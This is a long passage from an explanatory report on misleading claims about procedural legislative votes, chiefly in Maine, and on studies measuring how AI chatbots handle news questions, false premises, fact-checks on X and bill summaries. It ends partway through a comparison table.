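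The site was right about the number of Democrats and the effect on Roeder's request. The request needed only one more yea, so any one of the five could have admitted it. Each was therefore more responsible for the result than Senator Sullivan was for tabling the Epstein amendment, because the vice president could have broken a tie in that vote.

But lawmakers already had another bill on the subject, Representative Amy Kuhn's LD 524, which the Sun Journal reported was one of hundreds carried over from the session that ended in June. Lawmakers had dropped an earlier version of the ban because they feared it was unconstitutional. The Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that Republicans criticized the council's decision, although Kuhn was already preparing a revised version. Faulkingham's spokesperson would not say whether he backed her bill, but repeated that he wanted such images to be illegal.

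LD 524 had its hearing three weeks after the council vote. In *Kuhn introduces bill to strengthen protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, Maine House Democrats presented the bill as a way to close loopholes in the law. It took effect on April 16, 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). The law covers images altered to look like an identifiable child, as well as obscene AI-generated images that appear to show a minor, whether or not the minor is identifiable.

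Republicans could still argue that a second bill would have been a useful backup, since the first version had run into trouble and nobody knew in October whether the revision would pass. That is a fair criticism of the five Democrats, but it isn't evidence that they opposed a ban, and the claim that they did looks even weaker now that a ban is law. It would be accurate to say that five Democrats voted to keep out a second bill on AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

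The same reasoning could produce an equally unfair attack on Republicans. On the same morning, all four Republicans voted against admitting a bill to help trafficking victims in Maine after cuts in federal funding. They may have objected to the cost, doubted that it was an emergency, or had some other reason. An assistant that explains the procedure to defend the Democrats should also explain it to defend the Republicans.

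#### Tax relief and the "yellow flag" law

After the November appeals, The Maine Wire (2025) reported that Republicans saw the rejections as proof that top Democrats won't even consider popular, low-cost reforms from the minority party. The sheets partly support this. The council rejected four requests from Trey Stewart, the Senate Republican leader, including one on property tax relief for seniors, each by a 3–6 vote. But in October it had admitted his request on online driver education 9–1, so "won't even consider" goes too far.

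Maine House Republicans' press release *Democrats Block Bipartisan Public Safety and Mental Health Bill* (2025) concerned another request, a proposal to strengthen Maine's "yellow flag" law, which lets courts temporarily remove guns from people judged dangerous. "Block" fairly describes keeping a bill out of a session, and the release mentioned the coming appeal, which also failed. But it gave the vote as 10–6, which is impossible on a council of ten. Another copy from Maine House Republicans has the correct tally, 6–4.

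### How much members had to go on

The October meeting ran from 9:04 to 10:54 a.m., according to the Maine Legislature's *Legislative Council Meeting Summary* (2025). Even if members had spent all that time on the 258 requests, they would have averaged less than 26 seconds on each.

Othot explains that members vote without debate because the proposals are not yet full bills. The legislature had prepared a document with more details on each request, so members had more than titles to go on. But a description leaves much unspecified. Othot, for example, wrote that one request on food assistance was "apparently aimed at" countering new federal restrictions.

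Sponsors can explain more on appeal, but the council may still vote without discussion. Representative Grayson Lookner, a Democrat, wanted to stop police officers from hiding their identities behind masks. The council rejected his request 0–10 in October and 3–6 on appeal in November. The Sun Journal reported that the proposal was still undrafted at that point and that members voted without discussing it. Lookner said it would have exempted protective equipment, but there was no text to confirm that. Anyone claiming that the council "voted to let police wear masks" would therefore be assuming what an unwritten bill would have said and why members rejected it.

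Wyoming makes a similar choice more openly. In its budget sessions, held in even-numbered years, the state constitution allows bills other than the budget only if two-thirds of a chamber votes to introduce them. The whole chamber votes, and each bill already has a number and a text, so readers can see exactly what their own legislator refused to take up. But a bill can still fail with majority support, and a legislator who votes no may only object to considering the bill that session.

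### When a yea is a vote against the bill

Even after the council admits a bill, later votes on it can be misleading. A committee studies the bill and recommends that it "Ought to Pass" or "Ought Not to Pass". If members disagree, the committee sends the chamber more than one report, and legislators usually vote first on whether to accept the majority report. When the majority opposes the bill, a yea vote on accepting its report is a vote against the bill.

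On June 9, 2025, the state Senate voted 18–16 to accept an "Ought Not to Pass" report on L.D. 1974, according to the Maine Senate's *An Act to Affirm Parental Rights* (2025). The 18 senators who voted yea were voting to reject the bill. If one of them had voted nay, the motion would have failed on a tie and the bill would have stayed before the Senate.

Senators must keep this reversal in mind during debate. Stacey Guerin, a Republican who supported a bill on transgender athletes, urged her colleagues to "vote against the pending motion", the Sun Journal reported. Someone who later assumed that a yea vote meant support for the bill would mistake her opponents for her allies.

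Websites that track bills can make a vote against a bill look like a vote for it. BillSponsor's *Maine House Bill 1873* marks a motion to accept an "Ought Not to Pass" report as "Passed", although the bill failed. An assistant could conclude that the House passed the bill and list its 79 opponents as supporters.

Claims about state votes often omit the motion. In September 2026 a letter in the Boothbay Register, *Votes our state reps don’t want to highlight for reelection*, accused two legislators of having "voted to allow men to compete in women's sports". The letter gives the bill's number, LD 1134, but not the motion they voted on. If the motion was to accept an "Ought Not to Pass" report, a yea would support the claim that they opposed the bill, and a nay would contradict it.

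### Why assistants should find these votes harder

No published test appears to cover assistants' answers about Maine's council votes or its "Ought Not to Pass" motions. There are several reasons to expect assistants to do worse on these than on votes in Congress, but this is an inference.

Few independent sources explain the votes. A search for the rejected AI request could easily return The Maine Wire's account without the Bangor Daily News article on Kuhn's bill. The official sheet records the 5–5 vote but doesn't list LD 524 or the members' parties. An assistant could cite the sheet correctly and still leave the reader thinking that Democrats had stopped the ban.

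The records are also hard to connect. The April, October and November sheets have the same title, and a proposal can return under a different number. Once a request becomes a bill, an LD number replaces its LR number. Some requests don't appear on the sheets where a reader would expect them. The Maine Wire reported that the council had rejected a tax proposal from Senator Jeff Timberlake, but neither the October sheet nor the November appeals sheet lists it. It was probably among the late requests, which the Maine Legislature (2025) put under a separate item on the November agenda. An assistant that checked only those two sheets might wrongly conclude that the vote never happened.

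A model trained mostly on text about Congress may also misinterpret familiar terms. In Maine, "cloture" is the deadline for filing bill requests. "Emergency" can describe a reason to admit a proposal to the second session or a law that takes effect immediately, as LD 524 did.

The format of a roll-call sheet can also cause errors. The Maine Senate's sheet marks each vote with an X under "Yea", "Nay", "Absent" or "Excused". When software extracts the text, the columns can disappear, leaving an X beside every name and no way to tell how anyone voted. A model that answers anyway has to guess, perhaps from each senator's party.

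The council's sheets avoid that problem because they print "Yes" or "No" beside each name. An assistant that finds the right sheet should easily be able to report how a member voted. To explain why the member voted that way, or to find out whether the idea later became law, it needs sources that may be much harder to find.

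## How chatbots do on current news and viral posts

No one appears to have measured how often chatbots find the right roll-call record, but researchers have measured how well chatbots answer questions about the day's news. In other studies, journalists graded chatbots' answers, or researchers examined the replies people get when they ask a chatbot on X whether a post is true. Explaining a procedural vote requires several of the skills tested in this work, such as choosing a source, noticing a mistake in the question and including enough context.

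### Finding the right story

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about current events. Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services, each in a different language, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions for each service. The questions were about details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation.

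The table gives their scores, along with results from a smaller test in which 100 questions contained a false premise.

| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false-premise questions | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
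| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Newer models have since replaced all six, so these scores describe early 2026 and not what a reader would get today.

The scores for ordinary questions are also too high as a guide to everyday use, because the chatbots could choose from five possible answers. Someone who asks what a senator voted on doesn't supply a list that includes the right motion. On April 6 the researchers ran one day's questions with and without the five options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three AI graders marked the answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o mini lost 22.

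Most of the errors in the main test came from retrieval. In 38.8% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot failed to find enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it answered from a source on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. Turning off web search cut accuracy on the US and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 points.

The greater danger with votes is probably that a chatbot will answer from a source about a related but different question. Suzgun and colleagues call this answering "the wrong question correctly". One chatbot, for example, was asked about all imports and gave a figure for crude oil imports. Similarly, a chatbot asked about Susan Collins's vote to take up the Medicaid bill could answer from a reliable article about her vote on passage.

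Retrieval failed most often on local details and little-known people. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. Chatbots often answered the Hindi questions from English pages that gave different facts. Both results fit the expectation that chatbots will do worse on Maine's Legislative Council than on Congress, although the study didn't compare state and national politics.

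The low rate of misreading is encouraging, but it may not carry over to roll calls. A BBC article usually gives the answer in ordinary prose. A roll-call page lists the motion, the tally and the threshold, but doesn't explain what a yes vote would have done. A chatbot could find the right page and still miss that tabling an amendment defeats it.

Only 1.5% of the errors involved dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as the difference between "proposed" and "enacted". This figure doesn't show how often chatbots confuse the two, because it is a share of all errors and many of the questions didn't depend on such a distinction. The classification was also rough, since the three AI models that sorted the errors agreed unanimously on just over half of them.

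Citing a source did not guarantee accuracy either. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. Three of the chatbots almost never cited the BBC, which restricts AI companies' access to its site, but they usually found the same facts elsewhere. That would be harder if the only proper explanation of a vote were in a local newspaper that also blocked AI companies.

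### Questions with a false premise

For the smaller test, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news, added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and gave them to four chatbots. The chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions, but scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones.

In one altered question, chatbots had to identify the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The article had described the nine people who died, and one answer option repeated that description almost word for word. A chatbot that matched the words without checking whom they described would choose that option. A chatbot can make a similar mistake with votes if it finds a real "yea" beside a senator's name but misidentifies what the senator was voting on.

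The chatbots that pointed out the most false premises didn't always give the most correct answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out 78 but answered only 46 questions correctly, so it got at least 32 wrong despite pointing out the false premise. Grok 4 pointed out only 59 but answered 70 correctly, including at least 11 where it didn't point out the false premise.

Detecting a false premise and giving the right answer are different tasks. The first requires a chatbot to compare the user's assumption with the evidence, and the second requires it to find out what happened and report it. A chatbot can therefore detect that a story is wrong without finding the correct one, or find the correct facts without telling the user that the question was mistaken.

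The test measured the second skill imperfectly. In both sample questions printed in the paper, the right choice appears to have been "Insufficient information to answer", and elsewhere the paper treats a correct answer as one in which the chatbot abstained. A high score therefore shows that a chatbot avoided false answers, but not necessarily that it could have given the true ones.

Consider a user who asks about Collins, "Why did she vote for the Medicaid cuts?" The premise is wrong if it means that she voted to pass them. Four possible replies show how the two skills can come apart:

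| Reply | Corrects the premise? | Describes the votes correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| "She supported the tax relief in the bill." | No | No |
| "She didn't. She opposed the bill at every stage." | Yes | No |
| "She said the majority leader should usually decide which bills reach the floor, so she voted to take this one up. She later voted no on passage." | No | Yes |
| "She didn't vote to pass them. She voted to take up the bill containing them, then voted against passing it." | Yes | Yes |

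The second reply may be the most misleading because it resembles a fact-check. It corrects the user but leaves out the vote that the user probably had in mind. A test that measured only how often chatbots reject false premises would score it as a success.

The question about Collins is also difficult because its premise is partly right, so a search will find evidence that seems to confirm what the user believes. Many of the study's altered questions were also based on real events, but the researchers wrote them to mislead. The study used only 100 questions, all in English, so its results are better evidence that chatbots have this weakness than of how often it affects ordinary users.

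### Errors about law and missing context

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The BBC tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini. Newer models have since replaced both.

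The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer could have more than one problem.

Two of the factual errors concerned the law. Gemini wrote that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the change banned selling and supplying them. Perplexity wrote that surrogacy "is prohibited by law" in Czechia, where the law neither bans nor explicitly permits it. Both answers identified the right subject but got the legal effect wrong. An assistant would make the same kind of error by reporting that the Knesset had annexed the West Bank when members had only sent a bill to committee.

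These are two examples from a large study, and the EBU doesn't give a separate error rate for questions about law. It did find that assistants had more trouble with complicated timelines and fast-changing stories than with simple facts. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 46% of answers about why the United States bombed Yemen, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A question about a bill that goes through nine votes in one chamber is more like the Yemen question.

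#### Accurate statements that mislead

The study treated missing context as its own type of error. Journalists assessed whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information, and enough of the relevant viewpoints, to understand the subject. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the problem with "voted against a stock trading ban", a claim that refers to a real vote but leaves out much of what a reader needs to know.

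In one example, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. The researchers had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Both of ChatGPT's numbers were correct, but because it left out the 29, a reader would conclude that climate change had no effect on the great majority of the events.

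Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for each of the others. Sweden's public broadcaster suggested this was because Copilot gave the shortest answers. If so, a one-sentence answer to a viral claim may be more likely to leave out the motion or the later votes. A short answer can still include them, as the fourth reply about Collins does.

Overall, at most 14% of answers were accurate but lacked context to a degree that journalists considered serious. The actual share is probably lower, because some of the answers counted in that 14% would have contained factual errors as well.

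Assistants also sometimes rejected a true premise. Two NASA astronauts spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini told two of the broadcasters that this had not happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. An assistant that becomes quicker to challenge questions about votes could make the same mistake. If someone asked why Collins voted to take up the Medicaid bill, it might reply that she had opposed it.

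#### Asking for particular sources

The broadcasters began their questions with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which seems to have caused some sourcing errors. Journalists found incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, but in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Gemini often attributed information to the broadcaster while linking to another site or to nothing. In one case it introduced its answer as "drawing from NPR sources" and then listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR.

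The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the wording of the instruction without following it. Because the questions included the instruction, the study can't show how the assistants would have done without it. The figures for sourcing may be higher than ordinary users would have seen, particularly for Gemini. The instruction could also have affected accuracy by steering assistants away from better sources.

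Perplexity made a different mistake when Georgia's public broadcaster asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It found nothing about this on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. It would be the same error to conclude that a Maine council vote never took place because one official sheet doesn't list it.

Asking an assistant to use the Senate's own records is reasonable, but readers still need to open the link, because the instruction may change how the answer describes its sources without changing where the information came from.

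#### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison of its own results:

| Significant problem | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |

The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, and the method changed slightly between them. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so a move to more expensive products can't explain the better results. Missing context declined faster than inaccuracy, mainly because Gemini's rate fell from 36% to 5%. Copilot hardly changed.

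In the international results, 45% of answers had a significant problem, but that figure is less precise than it looks. The share ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences in language and in how strictly graders marked the answers may explain some of that gap. The graders also worked for organizations with a stake in how AI companies use their journalism.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German international broadcaster DW, says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No new international round appears to have taken place by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results. The study is therefore useful for the types of error it identified, but its percentages are too old to describe current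 assistants.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, people can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok, the platform's chatbot. These exchanges are closer to how people encounter claims about votes than tests based on news articles are. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted almost 1.7 million English-language posts on X asking Grok or Perplexity for a fact-check between February and September 2025, mainly about politics, economics and current events.

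*@Grok Is This True?* also compared both chatbots with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the professionals' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Across all the posts that both chatbots rated, the two agreed on 52.6%. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false.

The gap seems to have been smaller in another version of the study. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite its results for 188 posts, on which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok was 9.5 points behind the professionals in one version and 1.4 behind in the other, so it isn't clear how much worse it was. The professionals often disagreed with each other in both versions, so a chatbot that disagrees with one of them isn't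 necessarily wrong.

How people reach a chatbot may also matter. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through an API, the connection software developers use, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did. Suzgun and colleagues also used APIs, with web search turned on, so their high score for Grok 4 may not describe the answers X users were getting at the time.

In an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, reading AI fact-checks changed how accurately participants judged claims. The effect was about as large as professional fact-checks have had in other studies. The experiment didn't specifically test claims about procedural votes, but it gives a reason to care whether a quick answer on X mentions the motion.

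#### When the answer is neither true nor false

"Is this true?" is a poor question for many claims about votes. For example, an assistant would mislead the user by answering either "true" or "false" when asked about the Senate Republicans' post on Tammy Baldwin.

Wack and Warren measured how often Grok judges a post to be mixed rather than true or false. They collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and used another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify Grok's replies. Among the 24,439 posts in their final sample that had an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed. It declined to judge the rest.

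So Grok didn't rate every post either "true" or "false". It is harder to determine whether it used "mixed" for the right posts. The researchers had Perplexity rate a sample of the same posts. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, its ratings matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" ratings and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But Perplexity rated 100 of the 167 posts Grok had rated "mixed" as accurate.

The two chatbots were doing different tasks, so their disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Perplexity had to decide whether a post's central claim was accurate, while Grok could also consider what the post left out. If a post said that Baldwin voted nay, Perplexity could reasonably rate it "accurate" and Grok "mixed". The study doesn't show how many of the 100 posts were like this, or how many were simply accurate posts that Grok hedged on.

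People also found the middle category difficult. Two human coders read 100 of Grok's replies and agreed on 84% of them. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a reply was mixed. When both coders read Grok's answer as either "true" or "false", they agreed 99% of the time. Any test of procedural claims that asked only for a verdict would face the same problem, so it would be better to check whether the reply names the motion and explains its effect.

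Grok often gave readers little help in checking its replies. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. If a reply about a vote has no link, the user has to work out which of several roll calls Grok meant.

#### Predicting a fact-checker's rating

Researchers can also use PolitiFact's ratings to test chatbots on claims that fall between true and false. The six-step scale runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire" and includes ratings for statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which researchers led by Matthew DeVerna asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models struggled, but did better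 when the researchers gave them selected evidence.

The second result fits the finding that most errors about the news began with retrieval. The first is harder to interpret because a model can understand a claim and still choose a rating one step from PolitiFact's, or match the rating without understanding the claim. For example, PolitiFact's False rating of the WinSenate ad also covered a claim about a donor, so a model could have predicted the rating without knowing what the Senate had voted to table.

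A much smaller comparison gave better results. *Althea* (2026), a paper about a fact-checking tool of the same name, tested several general-purpose products on ten claims, three of which had mixed evidence or mixed ratings from fact-checkers. GPT-5 reached the right verdict on all ten, Google's AI Mode on nine and Perplexity on eight. Ten claims are too few to rank the products, but GPT-5's result shows that a chatbot can sometimes recognize a mixed case.

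### Notes written by AI

X also lets volunteers attach short corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, but people still rate them. A note has room to explain a vote as well as say whether a claim is true, so the format suits procedural claims better than asking "is this true?"

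Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026. It used Grok 4 Fast to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to write notes. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same group of posts, using ratings from more than 42,000 people.

Raters in the political center scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but nearly zero among right-leaning ones. Only 13% of AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of human notes. The researchers attribute this partly to timing, because the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and later notes get fewer ratings.

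Raters who were not fully satisfied with a note could mark it as "missing key points". On posts that had both AI and human notes, they did so at nearly the same rate for AI notes (38.4%) and human notes (39.0%), and it was the most common complaint about both. These percentages cover only critical ratings, so they don't show what share of all notes were incomplete. But they suggest that the AI notes' advantage came from something other than completeness. Raters more often praised the AI notes for their sources and neutral language.

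Raters were also more likely to mark AI notes as unnecessary (36.6% compared with 25.7%). Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the AI took a joke or an opinion literally and tried to correct it. With claims about votes, reading too literally could instead cause the AI to leave out a note that was needed. The AI first decided whether a post needed a note, and it skipped 29.0% of posts because it judged that people were unlikely to find them misleading. It might skip a post about Baldwin's nay after confirming that she had voted that way.

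Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the Community Notes that raters found helpful enough to display in June 2026. The AI writer used Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok specially trained to write notes. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, only AI had proposed one.

The researchers work for the company that runs X, and they measured whether raters approved of the notes, not whether fact-checkers would have agreed with them. This matters because the specially trained model learned from notes that people had found helpful. Raters from both parties might approve of a note that says "this was only a procedural vote" because it is true and sounds neutral. If few of them know that the vote kept the bill off the floor, the rating system may not catch that the note left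 this out.

Contributors on X can write a Community Note confirming that a post is accurate, but X won't display it, as Wack and Warren point out. Suppose someone correctly posts that Baldwin helped to block H.R. 7008, and others reply that she only voted on procedure. Grok could confirm the post if someone asked, but X wouldn't show a Community Note confirming it.

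## How models do on bills and parliamentary documents

An assistant that finds the right bill must also interpret it correctly. Some of the most discouraging evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), whose staff write the bill summaries on Congress.gov, the official site for federal legislation. In June 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried told a House committee that fewer than 3% of the AI-written summaries CRS had tested met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

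### The 3% figure

CRS has 12 people to write these summaries. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, told senators in 2026 that members of the current Congress had introduced more than 14,000 bills, FedScoop reported.

CRS had six AI products summarize about 1,000 bills to see whether AI could reduce the backlog. Employees reviewed 3,000 summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and found at most about 90 fit to publish. Each product apparently summarized only some of the bills, since six summaries of every bill would have made about 6,000.

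Donfried named the four standards, but public accounts of her testimony include no definitions or scoring guide. According to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, she said a summary is harder to write than it looks because it must describe how a bill would change existing law as well as what the bill does. For example, a bill might only replace "three years" with "five years" in one section of an older act. A model that reads the bill alone can report that change correctly without knowing what the period is for.

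CRS used the free versions of popular platforms, which the public accounts don't name. The accounts also differ on when the tests took place. FedScoop describes tests over two years, while First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, reports that Donfried's written testimony put them in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. The fiscal 2024 date fits what Newlen, who then led CRS, said at a hearing in March 2024. He said CRS was looking at a process to develop "five models" for bill summaries, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*. If the tests did end in September 2024, the products were at least 21 months old when Donfried testified, and AI companies have released several generations of models since.

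There is also no public breakdown of the failures by type or by product. Some summaries may contain invented provisions, while others may only omit a minor section. One product may have done much better than the rest. If each product had written 500 summaries and one had written all 90 that passed, its success rate would have been 18%, which is still poor but six times the headline figure.

CRS also doesn't appear to have reported how often a human analyst's first draft passes the same review, so it's hard to tell how much the 3% reflects bad summaries and how much a strict standard. Someone who asks an assistant about H.R. 7008 mainly needs to learn that it restricts stock purchases by members of Congress and requires voters to show photo ID. A summary could explain both points clearly and still not meet the standard for Congress.gov.

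A small trial with a looser standard had a better result. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes how Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and Grok to analyze the FoRGED Act, a Senate bill to overhaul how the Defense Department buys equipment. They asked the models to study past reforms, predict legal challenges and draft notes. The university called the results promising, but one bill can't show how often models make mistakes, and notes that an expert will revise don't have to be as reliable as a summary CRS publishes under its own name.

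### Is CRS too cautious?

CRS has since turned to smaller tasks. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that AI could, for example, identify the bills heading to the floor so that analysts can summarize those first. She didn't rule out AI summaries later, if the Library of Congress gets the money to train a model on legislative data.

CRS and the Library also plan to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The evaluation will take 12 months, according to Legis1, a political data vendor, so full results are unlikely before late 2027. CRS asked Congress for $1.6 million a year for five AI specialists and better models. But in the summer of 2026 the draft legislative branch spending bill mostly left out such investments, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*. It isn't clear whether the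 comparison depends on that money.

First Branch Forecast argues that CRS demands a certainty no tool can provide. Its main example is a CRS program that finds similar text in different bills. House staff can use it, but the public can't, because the Library doesn't consider it "authoritative" enough. The newsletter favors releasing such tools and telling users how confident to be in each match. It also notes that CRS has disclosed little about its summary tests, and asks whether newer products would do better. The newsletter isn't neutral, since its writers built their own prototype for tracking related bills.

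CRS has heard similar complaints from Congress. In 2024, the Committee on House Administration "strongly" encouraged CRS to prioritize AI summaries and consider interim solutions. The committee did so in a series of reports that began with *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023).

The critics are right that tests of old, free products are weak evidence of what CRS could do now, and that delay does harm, because thousands of bills have no CRS summary or get one late. But CRS has a good reason to be stricter than most publishers, because an assistant that found a mistaken summary on Congress.gov would probably repeat the mistake and cite an official source for it. CRS could label the summary "AI draft, not reviewed", which would warn someone reading the page, but an assistant might drop the label when it condensed the text.

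Some congressional staff already use AI to summarize legislation. Representative Keith Self's staff built a tool that summarizes newly introduced bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use AI, after the House Rules Committee received a summary of one of her amendments that included the words "Claude responded", FedScoop reported. An AI assistant looking for an official description of an amendment may therefore find one that another model wrote.

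### Guessing the reasons for a law

A summary covers what a bill would do, but people also ask why politicians want it. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested whether models could infer the official reasons for 15 proposed changes to Romanian law. Each proposal had a memorandum explaining its purpose. The researchers gave the models a description of the legal changes without the memorandum, and told them to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the most likely memorandum. Six models did this five times for each proposal, producing 450 outputs.

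Another model then scored each output from 1 to 5 against the real memorandum for the arguments covered, the accuracy of details such as dates and law numbers, and overall closeness.

| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments | Factual details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
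| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored well above the three from Meta. Among Meta's models, size made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B is almost nine times as large as Llama 3.1 8B but scored only slightly higher.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between the quality of its arguments and the accuracy of its factual details. It often identified the right kind of argument but supported it with a wrong date or an invented article number. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because a busy reader who sees a well-organized memorandum is less likely to check the details.

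Scores also depended on the type of law. Proposals that carried out European Union directives or amended procedures averaged 4.53. The reasons for such laws follow a standard pattern, so a model can guess them without knowing much about Romanian politics. A proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution averaged only 3.93. Lucau and Voicu concluded that the main risk for legislators is that models will invent plausible reasons when they lack local knowledge, rather than a stable ideological bias.

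#### Do the scores support that conclusion?

The results support only part of the claim. They can't establish that invention is a greater risk than ideological lean, because Lucau and Voicu didn't measure lean. None of the judge's three scores covers political slant, and the paper reports no comparison between proposals from left-wing and right-wing parties. A model could have argued more convincingly for one side's laws than for the other's without affecting the published averages.

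Even the evidence that models invent reasons is indirect. A low score means that an output differed from the memorandum, which could be because the model made something up or because it gave a sensible reason the memorandum left out. A memorandum is also a public argument for a law, so it may omit the political motive, and a model that guessed the real motive could lose points. The prompt asked for the most likely reasons, which required the models to guess.

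The judge never gave a score below 3, so even the worst guesses were rated average. It gave Llama 3.3 70B a 4 for arguments 97% of the time, which suggests that it wasn't making fine distinctions.

The judge also tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.56 between length and closeness. The OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote about 5,500 to 8,600 characters per answer, compared with 2,900 to 3,200 for Meta's. Longer answers may have been better because they had room for more arguments, but the judge may also have rewarded length itself. Part of the gap between the two groups of models could therefore be due to answer length.

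Human ratings could have helped settle this, but the paper reports none. It also doesn't name the judge model, even though Lucau and Voicu cite evidence that models rate their own writing more highly. Results from a separate automated measure of similarity in meaning differed almost completely from the judge's. That measure ranked GPT-5-chat first and GPT-5-mini last, while the judge scored them equally. Lucau and Voicu treat the judge as the better guide, which is reasonable for texts that can make the same argument in different words, but they couldn't confirm this without human raters.

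The difference between routine and unusual laws is more convincing, because the strong and weak models did poorly on mostly the same proposals. But it comes from only 15 proposals. Running each one five times shows how consistent a model is but doesn't add new laws to the sample.

Questions about votes raise a similar problem. If someone asked why Representative Matthew Moonen voted against his own tobacco-sales request in Maine, a model that found no statement from him could easily write a persuasive paragraph about public health. "The record doesn't give his reason" would be a better answer, but the Romanian test's scoring couldn't give credit for that kind of answer.

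### Why explaining a vote is a different task

A model can be good at summarizing bills or reconstructing the reasons for them and still be unable to explain a vote. The Senate's rejection of cloture on H.R. 7008 shows how the tasks differ:

| Task | What the model needs | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the bill | Its text and the laws it would change | Leaving out the photo-ID requirement |
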